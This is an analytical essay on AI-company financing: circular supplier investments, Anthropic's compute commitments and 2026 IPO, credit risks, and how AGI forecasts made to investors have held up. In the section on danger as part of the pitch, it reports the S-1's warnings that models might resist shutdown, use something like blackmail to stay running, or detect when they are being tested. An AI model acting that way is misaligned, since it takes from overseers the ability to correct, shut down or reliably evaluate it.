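In November 2025 Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud and to use Nvidia's systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. This is circular financing. The example below follows a single dollar to show how it works, using assumed amounts of 60 and 15 cents.

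1. Nvidia pays Anthropic a dollar for shares.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar to Microsoft for time on Azure.
3. Microsoft spends 60 cents of it on Nvidia chips and the rest on buildings, power and its own profit.
4. Nvidia, which paid 15 cents to have the chips made, reports 60 cents of sales and 45 cents of gross profit.

Nvidia records the original dollar as an investment rather than a cost, so the deal raises its reported profit immediately. In cash, Nvidia is down 55 cents, and it owns shares for which it paid a dollar. If Anthropic does well, Nvidia has bought the shares cheaply. If the shares become worthless, Nvidia has to write off the dollar, turning the 45-cent profit into a 55-cent loss. If another customer would have bought the same chips, the real loss is the full dollar.

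Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares at the listing, which gave it 0.91% of Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors infer that this purchase fulfilled the 2025 promise. Google also invested $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC's investment arm $500 million. Anthropic listed computing among its uses for the money, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026).

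The seven suppliers' $26 billion was 22% of the new money Anthropic raised. The rest came from the company's own share sales in its public offering, which total about $91.6 billion before fees. That figure includes the extra shares sold after the banks took up their full option, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Nvidia's investment was also small for a company that had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Even if every dollar Nvidia invested came back as chip orders, it would add less than 9% to one quarter's sales.

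### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

In the autumn of 2026, the press reported four very different totals for Anthropic's spending commitments. The totals differ partly because of new contracts and partly because they count different things.

| Total | Date and document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | 29 September, confidential draft S-1 seen by Reuters | Deals with six partners over about a decade, including equipment leases |
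| About $450 billion | 20 October, later draft seen by the Wall Street Journal | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years, without the Broadcom leases |
| About $800 billion | 26 October, first public S-1 | Outsiders' sums of minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November, amended S-1 | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, through 2045 |

The $518 billion is the sum of six figures that CNA gives from the Reuters report: $161.2 billion for leases of chips from Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for computing from Elon Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic could largely cancel the xAI deal with 90 days' notice, so it may end up paying less than the total. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals come to $413.7 billion, which matches Anthropic's statement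 that it must pay about 80% regardless of use.

The Wall Street Journal's figure of $450 billion is lower, although it comes from a newer draft. The Journal's report, quoted by thezvi, describes the $450 billion as cloud computing agreements. The total includes up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips and were left out of the September figure. Adding the Broadcom leases would bring the total to about $610 billion.

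Anthropic left the total blank in its first public S-1, so Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the deals described in the filing and got $782 to $807 billion. About half of the increase since September comes from an estimated $125 to $150 billion for Google-designed chips that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Nscale and Lambda account for another $86 billion of the increase, and the maximum for the xAI deal, now with xAI's parent SpaceX, grew by $36 billion. The minimum for the Google deal rose to $114.5 billion and the minimum for the Microsoft deal to $44.9 billion.

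The best figure for what Anthropic says it has committed is $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The earlier totals don't add up to it item by item, because the S-1 mentions some deals without describing them and the figures cover different periods. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is more useful than any of the totals for judging whether Anthropic can pay. Its revenue run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, according to bdnews24 (2026), so those payments would take 87% of its revenue if it stopped growing.

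### OpenAI's deals with its suppliers

OpenAI's suppliers have used several arrangements. The table gives the terms the companies announced, except for Oracle's, which the Wall Street Journal reported.

| Supplier | What OpenAI agreed to buy | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion of Azure services (October 2025) | Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion |
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of systems (letter of intent, September 2025) | Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in stages, then agreed to invest $30 billion in February 2026 |
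| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips (October 2025) | OpenAI may buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each |
| Oracle | About $300 billion of computing over some five years from 2027 | None |

Companies measure data centres by the power they draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia's deal shows that a headline figure may not be a firm commitment. The letter of intent did not bind either side, and the investment that followed was less than a third of the maximum.

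AMD gives OpenAI shares in itself, in stages, as OpenAI buys chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. This reverses the usual circular deal, in which the supplier takes a stake in its customer. In effect OpenAI gets a discount, and AMD's other shareholders pay for it through dilution. They may still gain if OpenAI's orders persuade other customers to choose AMD over Nvidia.

Oracle has no stake in OpenAI, so it would not gain from a rise in OpenAI's value. It has borrowed heavily because it has to build data centres before OpenAI pays for them. OpenAI's costs exceed its revenue, so Oracle risks not being paid.

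### The Federal Trade Commission's findings

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain documents about three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), found that the cloud companies had received shares in the AI companies, rights to part of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to limit the AI companies' dealings with others. The contracts also required the AI companies to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

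The staff identified three ways the partnerships could harm competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other AI companies to get chips and engineers, make it expensive for an AI company to change its cloud supplier, and give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information about a firm it competes with. The staff described these as risks and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

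Anthropic now has less reason to fear depending on one supplier, because it runs its models on four kinds of chips and buys from all three large cloud providers. But it is now tied to several suppliers by contracts it cannot leave.

### Supplier credit or weak demand?

Aircraft and machinery makers have long lent customers the money to buy their products. This is ordinary supplier credit if the customer can repay it from its own sales, but it becomes dangerous when the supplier's money is the main reason the customer can buy. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent heavily to young network companies and reported the resulting orders as sales. When many of those customers went bankrupt, the suppliers lost the loans and the orders.

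The European Central Bank (ECB) sees some resemblance. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that circular financing makes it hard to gauge the real demand for AI. One way to check is to compare an AGI company's revenue from customers with what it pays for compute.

Anthropic currently passes this test. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.2 billion and its compute and infrastructure cost about $18.8 billion, according to Observer. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. Most of its investors' money, including the suppliers', was therefore unspent and could not have sustained the orders. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months, according to bdnews24.

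Some of these customers are not independent of the circle. The 48% of revenue that comes through the cloud companies is probably mostly from resale to other businesses, but it may include some of the cloud companies' own use of Claude. Other customers are start-ups that pay with venture capital. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to use Claude less.

Anthropic would have failed the same test in 2025, when it had $4.6 billion of revenue and spent $7.33 billion on compute. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, also summarises leaked accounts in which OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs that year. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier, so OpenAI apparently paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion by July 2026, so that comparison may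 look better now, but it has not published accounts that would confirm this.

The test is also of little use for judging contracts that have not started. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything, which is more than Anthropic's run rate in October. Demand looks real so far, and Anthropic has committed to spending as though demand will keep growing quickly.

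### Do fixed bills make companies release models sooner?

In theory, a fixed bill should not affect when a company releases a model. A company maximizing profit would choose the same date whether its rent was $10 billion or $70 billion. Take-or-pay contracts matter because they reduce what a company saves by delaying, since it must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it.

Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October. If postponing a model had delayed this growth, and the similar growth of later months, by one month, Anthropic would have lost about $10 billion of revenue over the following year. If it paid for chips only as customers used them, a smaller compute bill would offset some of that loss. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would save almost nothing, so the delay would cost more. The next year's commitments of $70.7 billion come to about $194 million a day.

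Some of Anthropic's financing also becomes more expensive if its revenue grows too slowly. Under a March 2026 deal, it can pay some of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion of notes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The notes normally pay 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost about $1.7 billion more a year. Each dollar of notes would convert into about $1.18 of shares, at the expense of other shareholders.

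For now, a shortage of chips weakens this pressure. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, and it treats its chips as one pool for research and customers. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its compute spending went to serving customers. If it held back a new model, it could keep selling the old ones and give the spare chips to researchers. The pressure will grow if chip deliveries overtake demand. Compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

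There is little evidence that such bills have brought any particular release forward. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, nine days before it set the price of its shares, but AI companies release models so often that the timing is weak evidence. The contracts give managers a reason to hurry, but only internal records could show how much this influenced them.

### What happens if lenders withdraw?

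Anthropic has borrowed little compared with what it has raised by selling shares, but many of its suppliers depend on lenders. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that if the suppliers' financing becomes unavailable or more expensive, the computing it has ordered may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

In November 2026 investors got some idea of how this could start. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq had already fallen more than 10% from its peak after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. It then fell another 10% in the week of Anthropic's listing, the index's worst week since 2020. On 25 November Anthropic's shares traded as low as $73.85, which made Amazon's shares and notes in the company worth about $32 billion less than at the listing price. Debt was only one of several causes. Interest rates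 were also rising, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned, although the board soon reinstated him.

Bond yields were a clearer sign of credit risk. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out, had bonds trading at a yield of almost 18%, according to CNA. At that rate, a company that borrowed another $1 billion for chips would pay about $180 million a year in interest. If it had already agreed the rent with an AGI company, it might lose money by supplying the chips. The cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave also reached record levels.

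If a data centre is cancelled, the AGI company may owe no rent on it. Nscale, for instance, can bill Anthropic only for capacity it delivers. But after a cancellation, Anthropic would have fewer chips than it planned for and would have to rent others at short notice, which usually costs more.

Suppliers have tried to keep lenders willing to finance AI companies by taking on part of the risk. In October, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, in a deal worth $63 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must make up any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the remaining debt. If $59 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay about $23 billion and the lenders would lose about $16 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business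 School told Fortune that such guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

Outsiders cannot easily see how much risk has built up. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on the technology companies' balance sheets.

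Anthropic could survive a long freeze in lending. It had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and credit lines at the end of September, and the share sales added about $118 billion before fees. Together these would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times. Companies that still need to raise money are more exposed. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main shareholders, fell 14% on 25 November, partly because investors feared that OpenAI would struggle to raise more.

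### A hedge fund and governments as investors

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he also runs, rather than from venture capitalists or a supplier. High-Flyer uses AI to trade shares, and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own work before the United States restricted their sale to China. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

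DeepSeek had one owner and no outside investors to repay, so it could give its models away and leave profit for later. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek produced strong models without the commitments that Anthropic has made. But it depends on its owner's priorities and his hedge fund's profits, and few hedge funds could pay for a hundred billion dollars of compute.

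Governments invest partly for benefits that a private shareholder cannot collect. Britain has put public money into Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's London laboratory. If Ineffable stays in Britain, the country gains skilled jobs, taxes and some access to the technology, even if the shares earn little. The stake can't guarantee these benefits, since researchers can leave and a foreign company could buy the laboratory, as Google bought DeepMind.

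Gulf states invest much more. They have oil income to invest and want industries that will outlast it. A stake in an AGI company may also help them attract data centres and chips. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is expected to help pay for Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre plan. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025.

Anthropic had earlier been reluctant to take such money. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment, although doing so would probably enrich "dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without the region's capital, and he hoped to limit the investors' influence by giving them only a financial stake. His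 message is unusually direct evidence that the cost of compute can change whose money an AGI company accepts.

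## What do companies tell investors about AGI, and how have the claims held up?

AGI companies raise money long before they have AGI, so investors must rely partly on what the companies tell them about the future. Most of the claims concern when AGI will arrive, how large its market will be, whether the leading companies will become impossible to catch, and who can safely build a dangerous technology. Most of the revenue forecasts whose dates have passed were too low. The companies' predicted dates for AGI have been less accurate, and often they gave no date.

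### When AGI will arrive

In May 2019, two months after OpenAI announced a company that could accept investors' money, Sam Altman told a venture capital event that OpenAI had never earned revenue and had no idea how it might. He said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. In its operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

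Altman gave no date, so his claim can't be judged overdue. But he was wrong about the order of events. OpenAI earned billions of dollars from ChatGPT, to its investors' benefit, without first building a system that could tell it how to make money.

In April 2024, while xAI was raising money, Elon Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human "next year, within two years". By April 2026, no model was generally agreed to have met that description. It is fair to count Musk's forecast as a miss, since months later Anthropic was still telling investors that such a system was in the future.

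Safe Superintelligence raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 by promising to work on one goal and one product. Its chief executive at the time, Daniel Gross, told Reuters that the company would spend "a couple of years" on research before bringing the product to market. More than two years later it has released nothing, but "a couple of years" is too vague for this to count as a broken promise.

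Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2025 letter that superintelligence was "now in sight". He published it on the day Meta reported its quarterly results and told shareholders to expect higher spending in 2026. As evidence, he said that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly. He gave no date or test for his claim, so shareholders cannot tell whether he was right.

Anthropic's S-1 gave investors a fuller description of what the company calls "powerful AI". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, which draws on a September draft, such a system "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". It could also control laboratory equipment and robots, and work for weeks with little or no human help. This is close to the definition in Dario Amodei's essays. The deadline for his forecast of such a system falls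 between January 2027 and January 2028.

### How large the market will be

Companies selling shares often estimate their total addressable market, meaning what they would earn if they won every possible customer. In its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX estimated its own at $28.5 trillion, with AI as the largest part. Mint's *See how Anthropic arrived at its mind-boggling $40 trillion market opportunity* reports that Anthropic said in October that knowledge workers had produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, though it did not label any figure as its addressable market. That is about a third of the world's output, which Mint, citing the World Bank, puts at $118 trillion.

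The $40 trillion measures the value of work that people do now, not what customers would pay an AI company to do it. If AI did all this work at a tenth of the present cost, customers would spend $4 trillion, and Anthropic would have to share that with its rivals. Anthropic also cited the research firm IDC's estimate that AI would have a global economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and said the true figure could be higher. IDC's figure is a total over several years, so it implies a much smaller market than $40 trillion a year.

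Such claims are almost impossible to disprove, because a company that wins 1% of its market can always say the other 99% is still available. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, or 0.17% of $40 trillion.

Investors did not need to believe the $40 trillion figure to buy Anthropic's shares. The investment bank Oppenheimer recommended them based on an estimated market of $5.3 trillion in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*. Oppenheimer forecasts revenue of $275.1 billion in 2028 and an operating profit of more than 20% of that, or at least $55 billion. Anthropic's valuation at its listing, about $1.5 trillion, was about 27 times that profit. To meet the forecast, revenue would have to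 quadruple from its third-quarter rate in about two years, but it would still be less than 1% of the value of knowledge work.

### Whether anyone can catch the leaders

In the spring of 2023 Anthropic was trying to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. In an investor pitch deck obtained by TechCrunch, the company said it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It wrote that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

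This gave investors a reason to hurry, because a fund that waited for proof might invest too late. The argument assumes that companies with the best models can use them to build still better ones, or to earn the money to do so.

No single company has held a secure lead since then. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after users took to Google's Gemini 3, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, but warned that "the lead could be fleeting". thezvi judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, but thought by late October that its Opus 5.5 had put it back in front. These are judgements by journalists and commentators, and the first two concern business as well as model quality.

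Anthropic's 2023 claim could still be right despite the changes of leader, because it referred to "companies" in the plural. It would hold if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept overtaking one another while everyone else fell behind. The claim was also about what would happen after the models of 2025 and 2026, and that period has only just begun. FutureSearch forecasts that most of the well-funded neolabs will need until the 2030s to match the best models, which fits the claim quite well. The claim would be wrong if a newcomer produced one of the world's best models in 2027 or 2028.

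### Revenue forecasts and results

Revenue forecasts are much easier to check. The table compares some of them with later results. The forecasts for OpenAI and the first one for Anthropic come from press reports of what the companies told investors or expected. The last two appear in Asianet Newsable's December 2025 article, which cites the Financial Times.

| Company | Forecast | When reported | Result |
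|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 billion of revenue in 2024 | December 2022 | About $3.7 billion |
| OpenAI | $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025 | September 2024 | $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts |
| Anthropic | Run rate above $850 million at the end of 2024 | December 2023 | About $1 billion |
| Anthropic | $4.2 billion of revenue in 2025 | Late 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Anthropic | First profit in 2028 | Late 2025 | Operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then a loss in the third |

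OpenAI's 2024 revenue was almost four times its forecast from two years earlier. The forecast for Anthropic's 2025 revenue is less impressive, because it appeared when most of the year was over. The table covers only two companies, both of which did exceptionally well. Start-ups that failed presumably showed investors forecasts too, and a record that included them would look worse.

The companies have forecast their costs less reliably than their revenue. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to use up $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast.

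A company's run rate, or annualised revenue, is the revenue of its latest month or so multiplied up to a full year, and it can make results look better than they are. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI would end the year with $20 billion of annualised revenue. Asianet Newsable's article lists that figure as OpenAI's projected revenue for 2025, but the actual revenue was about $13 billion. Anthropic (2025) announced in September that its run rate had passed $5 billion in August and called itself "the fastest-growing technology company in history". Its revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion.

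Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue in the autumn of 2026 differ. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it at nearly $70 billion. In October, two sources told Reuters about OpenAI's talks with investors, and one said the company gave the figure as $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Somebody may have mistaken the projection for the current figure, or the two reports may use different measures of revenue. OpenAI declined to comment and has published no accounts, so both figures are unconfirmed.

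Whether Anthropic makes money depends on which figure from its published accounts is used. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. Adjusted figures usually leave out costs such as employees' shares. The net loss includes a $72.4 billion charge for notes that investors can convert into shares, which rose in value as Anthropic did. This charge involved no cash, so the operating loss is the best guide to how the business did.

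### Danger as part of the pitch

Anthropic has long argued that people who worry about AI should build it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in July 2023 that the company thought researchers could not make advanced models safe through theory alone, so a company devoted to safety had to build such models itself. If that reasoning is right, an investor who pays for Anthropic's chips is also paying for safety.

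Anthropic makes the same case in its S-1. Its founders write in a letter to shareholders that they created the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says the filing suggests Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with those dangers.

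Companies must list the risks to their business in an S-1, and Anthropic devotes 93 of its 335 pages to them. SpaceX devoted 38 of 277, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic writes that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a lot of autonomy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warns that models might resist being shut down, or use something like blackmail to stay in operation. Anthropic also uses its models to develop their successors, which could inherit flaws that are hard to find. It says it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophe, because the damage might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

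Other passages make it hard to rely on the claim that Anthropic will be careful. The company decides whether each model is safe enough to release, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that it cannot promise to judge correctly. In the September draft, it admitted that models may detect when they are being tested, which limits what can be learned from the tests. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that the company uses the phrase "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times but also states that it cannot assure investors of achieving it.

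Critics disagree about whether Anthropic overstates or understates the danger of AI. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks readers can admire the company's goals without relying on them, and has argued elsewhere that apocalyptic fears distract people from present harms. By contrast, thezvi complains that in its S-1, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling AI as a routine problem, and tries to sound like a normal company.

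Testing whether Anthropic is the safest builder would require comparable records of accidents, misuse and safety measures at several companies, but the S-1 covers only Anthropic.

### What the law allows companies to claim

Companies include all these warnings partly for legal reasons. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if an S-1 contains a false statement about something important or leaves out a fact that readers needed. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show they investigated properly.

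Damages for an important false statement in an S-1 can be large. Anthropic sold about 1.13 billion shares to the public at $83. If a court found such a statement in its S-1 and the shares were worth $60 when investors sued, the company could owe up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that it could show had another cause. An investor who paid $111 on the first day could still claim only for the fall below $83.

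A company's forecasts get less legal protection in an initial public offering (IPO), when it first sells shares to the public, than they do later. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies a safe harbour, which protects a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors who sue cannot prove that the company knew it was false. The safe harbour excludes IPOs. Judges may still excuse a forecast in an IPO's S-1 filing if specific warnings accompanied it, so a careful lawyer would tell Anthropic to mention every serious danger, whether or not its founders worry about it.

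In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court decided that an honest opinion in a registration statement does not become a false statement just because it turns out wrong. The company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that would have changed how a reasonable investor understood it. An investor suing over Anthropic's stated belief that AI's impact could exceed $22.5 trillion would have to show that the company did not believe this or had left out such facts.

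Companies can speak much more freely to private investors because they don't have to file an S-1, and an investor who sues for fraud under federal law must usually show that the company lied knowingly or recklessly and that the investor relied on the lie. In its 2023 deck, Anthropic said that the leaders would be too far ahead to catch. In its S-1, it warned that it might be "unable to train models that remain competitive" if it could not get enough computing power. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have been more cautious because it had become liable for its mistakes.

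The law also restricts other statements around a listing. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had filed a confidential draft, it gave almost no details because the rule it relied on permits only a bare notice before a company begins its offer.

Regulators have punished false claims about AI, but the best-known cases concern what a product could already do:

- In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, of overstating their use of AI. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data to predict which companies would succeed, when it did not. The firms paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings.
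- In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.
- In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did so by hand, and the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

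A regulator could prove each of these accusations by checking how the product worked at the time. But to challenge a prediction that superintelligence is in sight, it would need evidence of what the speaker believed, such as internal messages that contradicted the public statement. The law therefore does little to discourage vague optimism about AGI, and gives companies a reason to avoid specific claims.

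### Anthropic's listing

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its proposed range. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to sell extra shares. That larger sum beat SpaceX's June record of $85.7 billion, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Chip and cloud companies separately bought $26 billion of shares, which brought the total to about $119.5 billion. Almost $2 billion of that went to the founders for shares they sold.

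Trading began the next day at $111.50. The price briefly reached about $115 and closed at $97.17, on a day when the Nasdaq index fell 2.3%, according to NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?*. At the closing price, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, or about $1.77 trillion including shares it has promised to employees and others. Press reports use both figures, but the second is the one comparable with the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price.

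The shares soon lost this gain. On 24 November, the fourth day of trading, they closed at $81.91, below the $83 offer price, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. SpaceX took about a month to fall below its offer price, and Facebook only two days in 2012, so an early fall does little to predict how a company will do in the end. But steep falls are common after large listings. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the biggest by the financial firm Truist, in which more than half of the shares fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

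The high demand doesn't show that investors are confident about AGI, because some buyers have other reasons to buy. Funds that copy a stock market index have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index, whatever their managers think of its plans. The research firm Intropic estimates that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). An analyst quoted there, Lukas Muehlbauer, thinks some other buyers simply didn't want to miss a rare opportunity.

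Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value also changed for ordinary financial reasons that gave little evidence about when AGI would arrive. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered this to $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after share prices fell across the technology industry on 5 November.

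### Is talk of AGI marketing?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the promise of AGI helps companies justify enormous spending with uncertain returns and resist regulation. If AGI might cure diseases and transform the economy, this year's losses and complaints about present products look unimportant. The critics have good evidence that such talk is useful to companies. In its 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic used the prospect of a lead that rivals could not close to ask for money, and Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was in sight while asking shareholders to accept higher costs.

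Warnings about the dangers of AI can also help a company sell its products. Amodei told Fortune that business customers want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). When Anthropic announced its September 2025 funding, it named its focus on safety as a cause of its growth. A company known for caution looks like a better supplier to customers who believe AI is dangerous. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that some people in Silicon Valley also see Amodei's warnings as a way to shut out competitors.

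The best reply is that several founders held these views before they could earn much from them. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, two years before he helped found DeepMind, when few investors were interested. Altman told Musk in a May 2015 email that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought it almost certainly wasn't, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* quotes an interview from when OpenAI started as a nonprofit, in which Altman was already explaining how many AI systems might restrain one that bad actors controlled. His email is weaker evidence than Legg's thesis, because he was writing to a billionaire whose support he wanted.

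Another reply is that a company that only wanted to sell shares would not mention human extinction. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said that small investors had "every reason to question that path", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). But by the time of the listing, Anthropic had little choice but to disclose the risk, because its founders had talked about extinction for years and leaving it out of the S-1 would have invited lawsuits. Demand for the shares also far exceeded supply, so the warning evidently did not deter many investors. Amodei's earlier warnings are better evidence of his sincerity, since no securities law required them.

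Revenue growth answers only part of the charge, because a company can sell a very good programming tool and still be wrong about AGI. Spending of $17 billion in a quarter suggests that customers find the products useful, but even this is disputed. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology industry.

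The two sides may be describing the same people. Investors looking for a company that could return a hundred times their money will tend to choose founders who expect AGI soon, and those founders will be most persuasive if they mean it. Researchers who expect slow progress rarely try to raise $5 billion. The industry's leaders would then be mostly sincere and, as a group, too optimistic. If so, knowing that a founder is sincere would not help investors much in judging whether he is right.

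Comparing what companies say in public with what they plan for in private would give better evidence of their sincerity. If a chief executive told investors to expect AGI in two years while his finance department budgeted for ordinary software growth, his forecast would be a sales pitch. Lawsuits sometimes make private documents public, as Musk's case against OpenAI did with Altman's email. Researchers could also collect dated forecasts and check whether founders predict AGI sooner when they are raising money than when they are not. Musk's 2024 forecast would fit that pattern, but one case is not enough to establish it.

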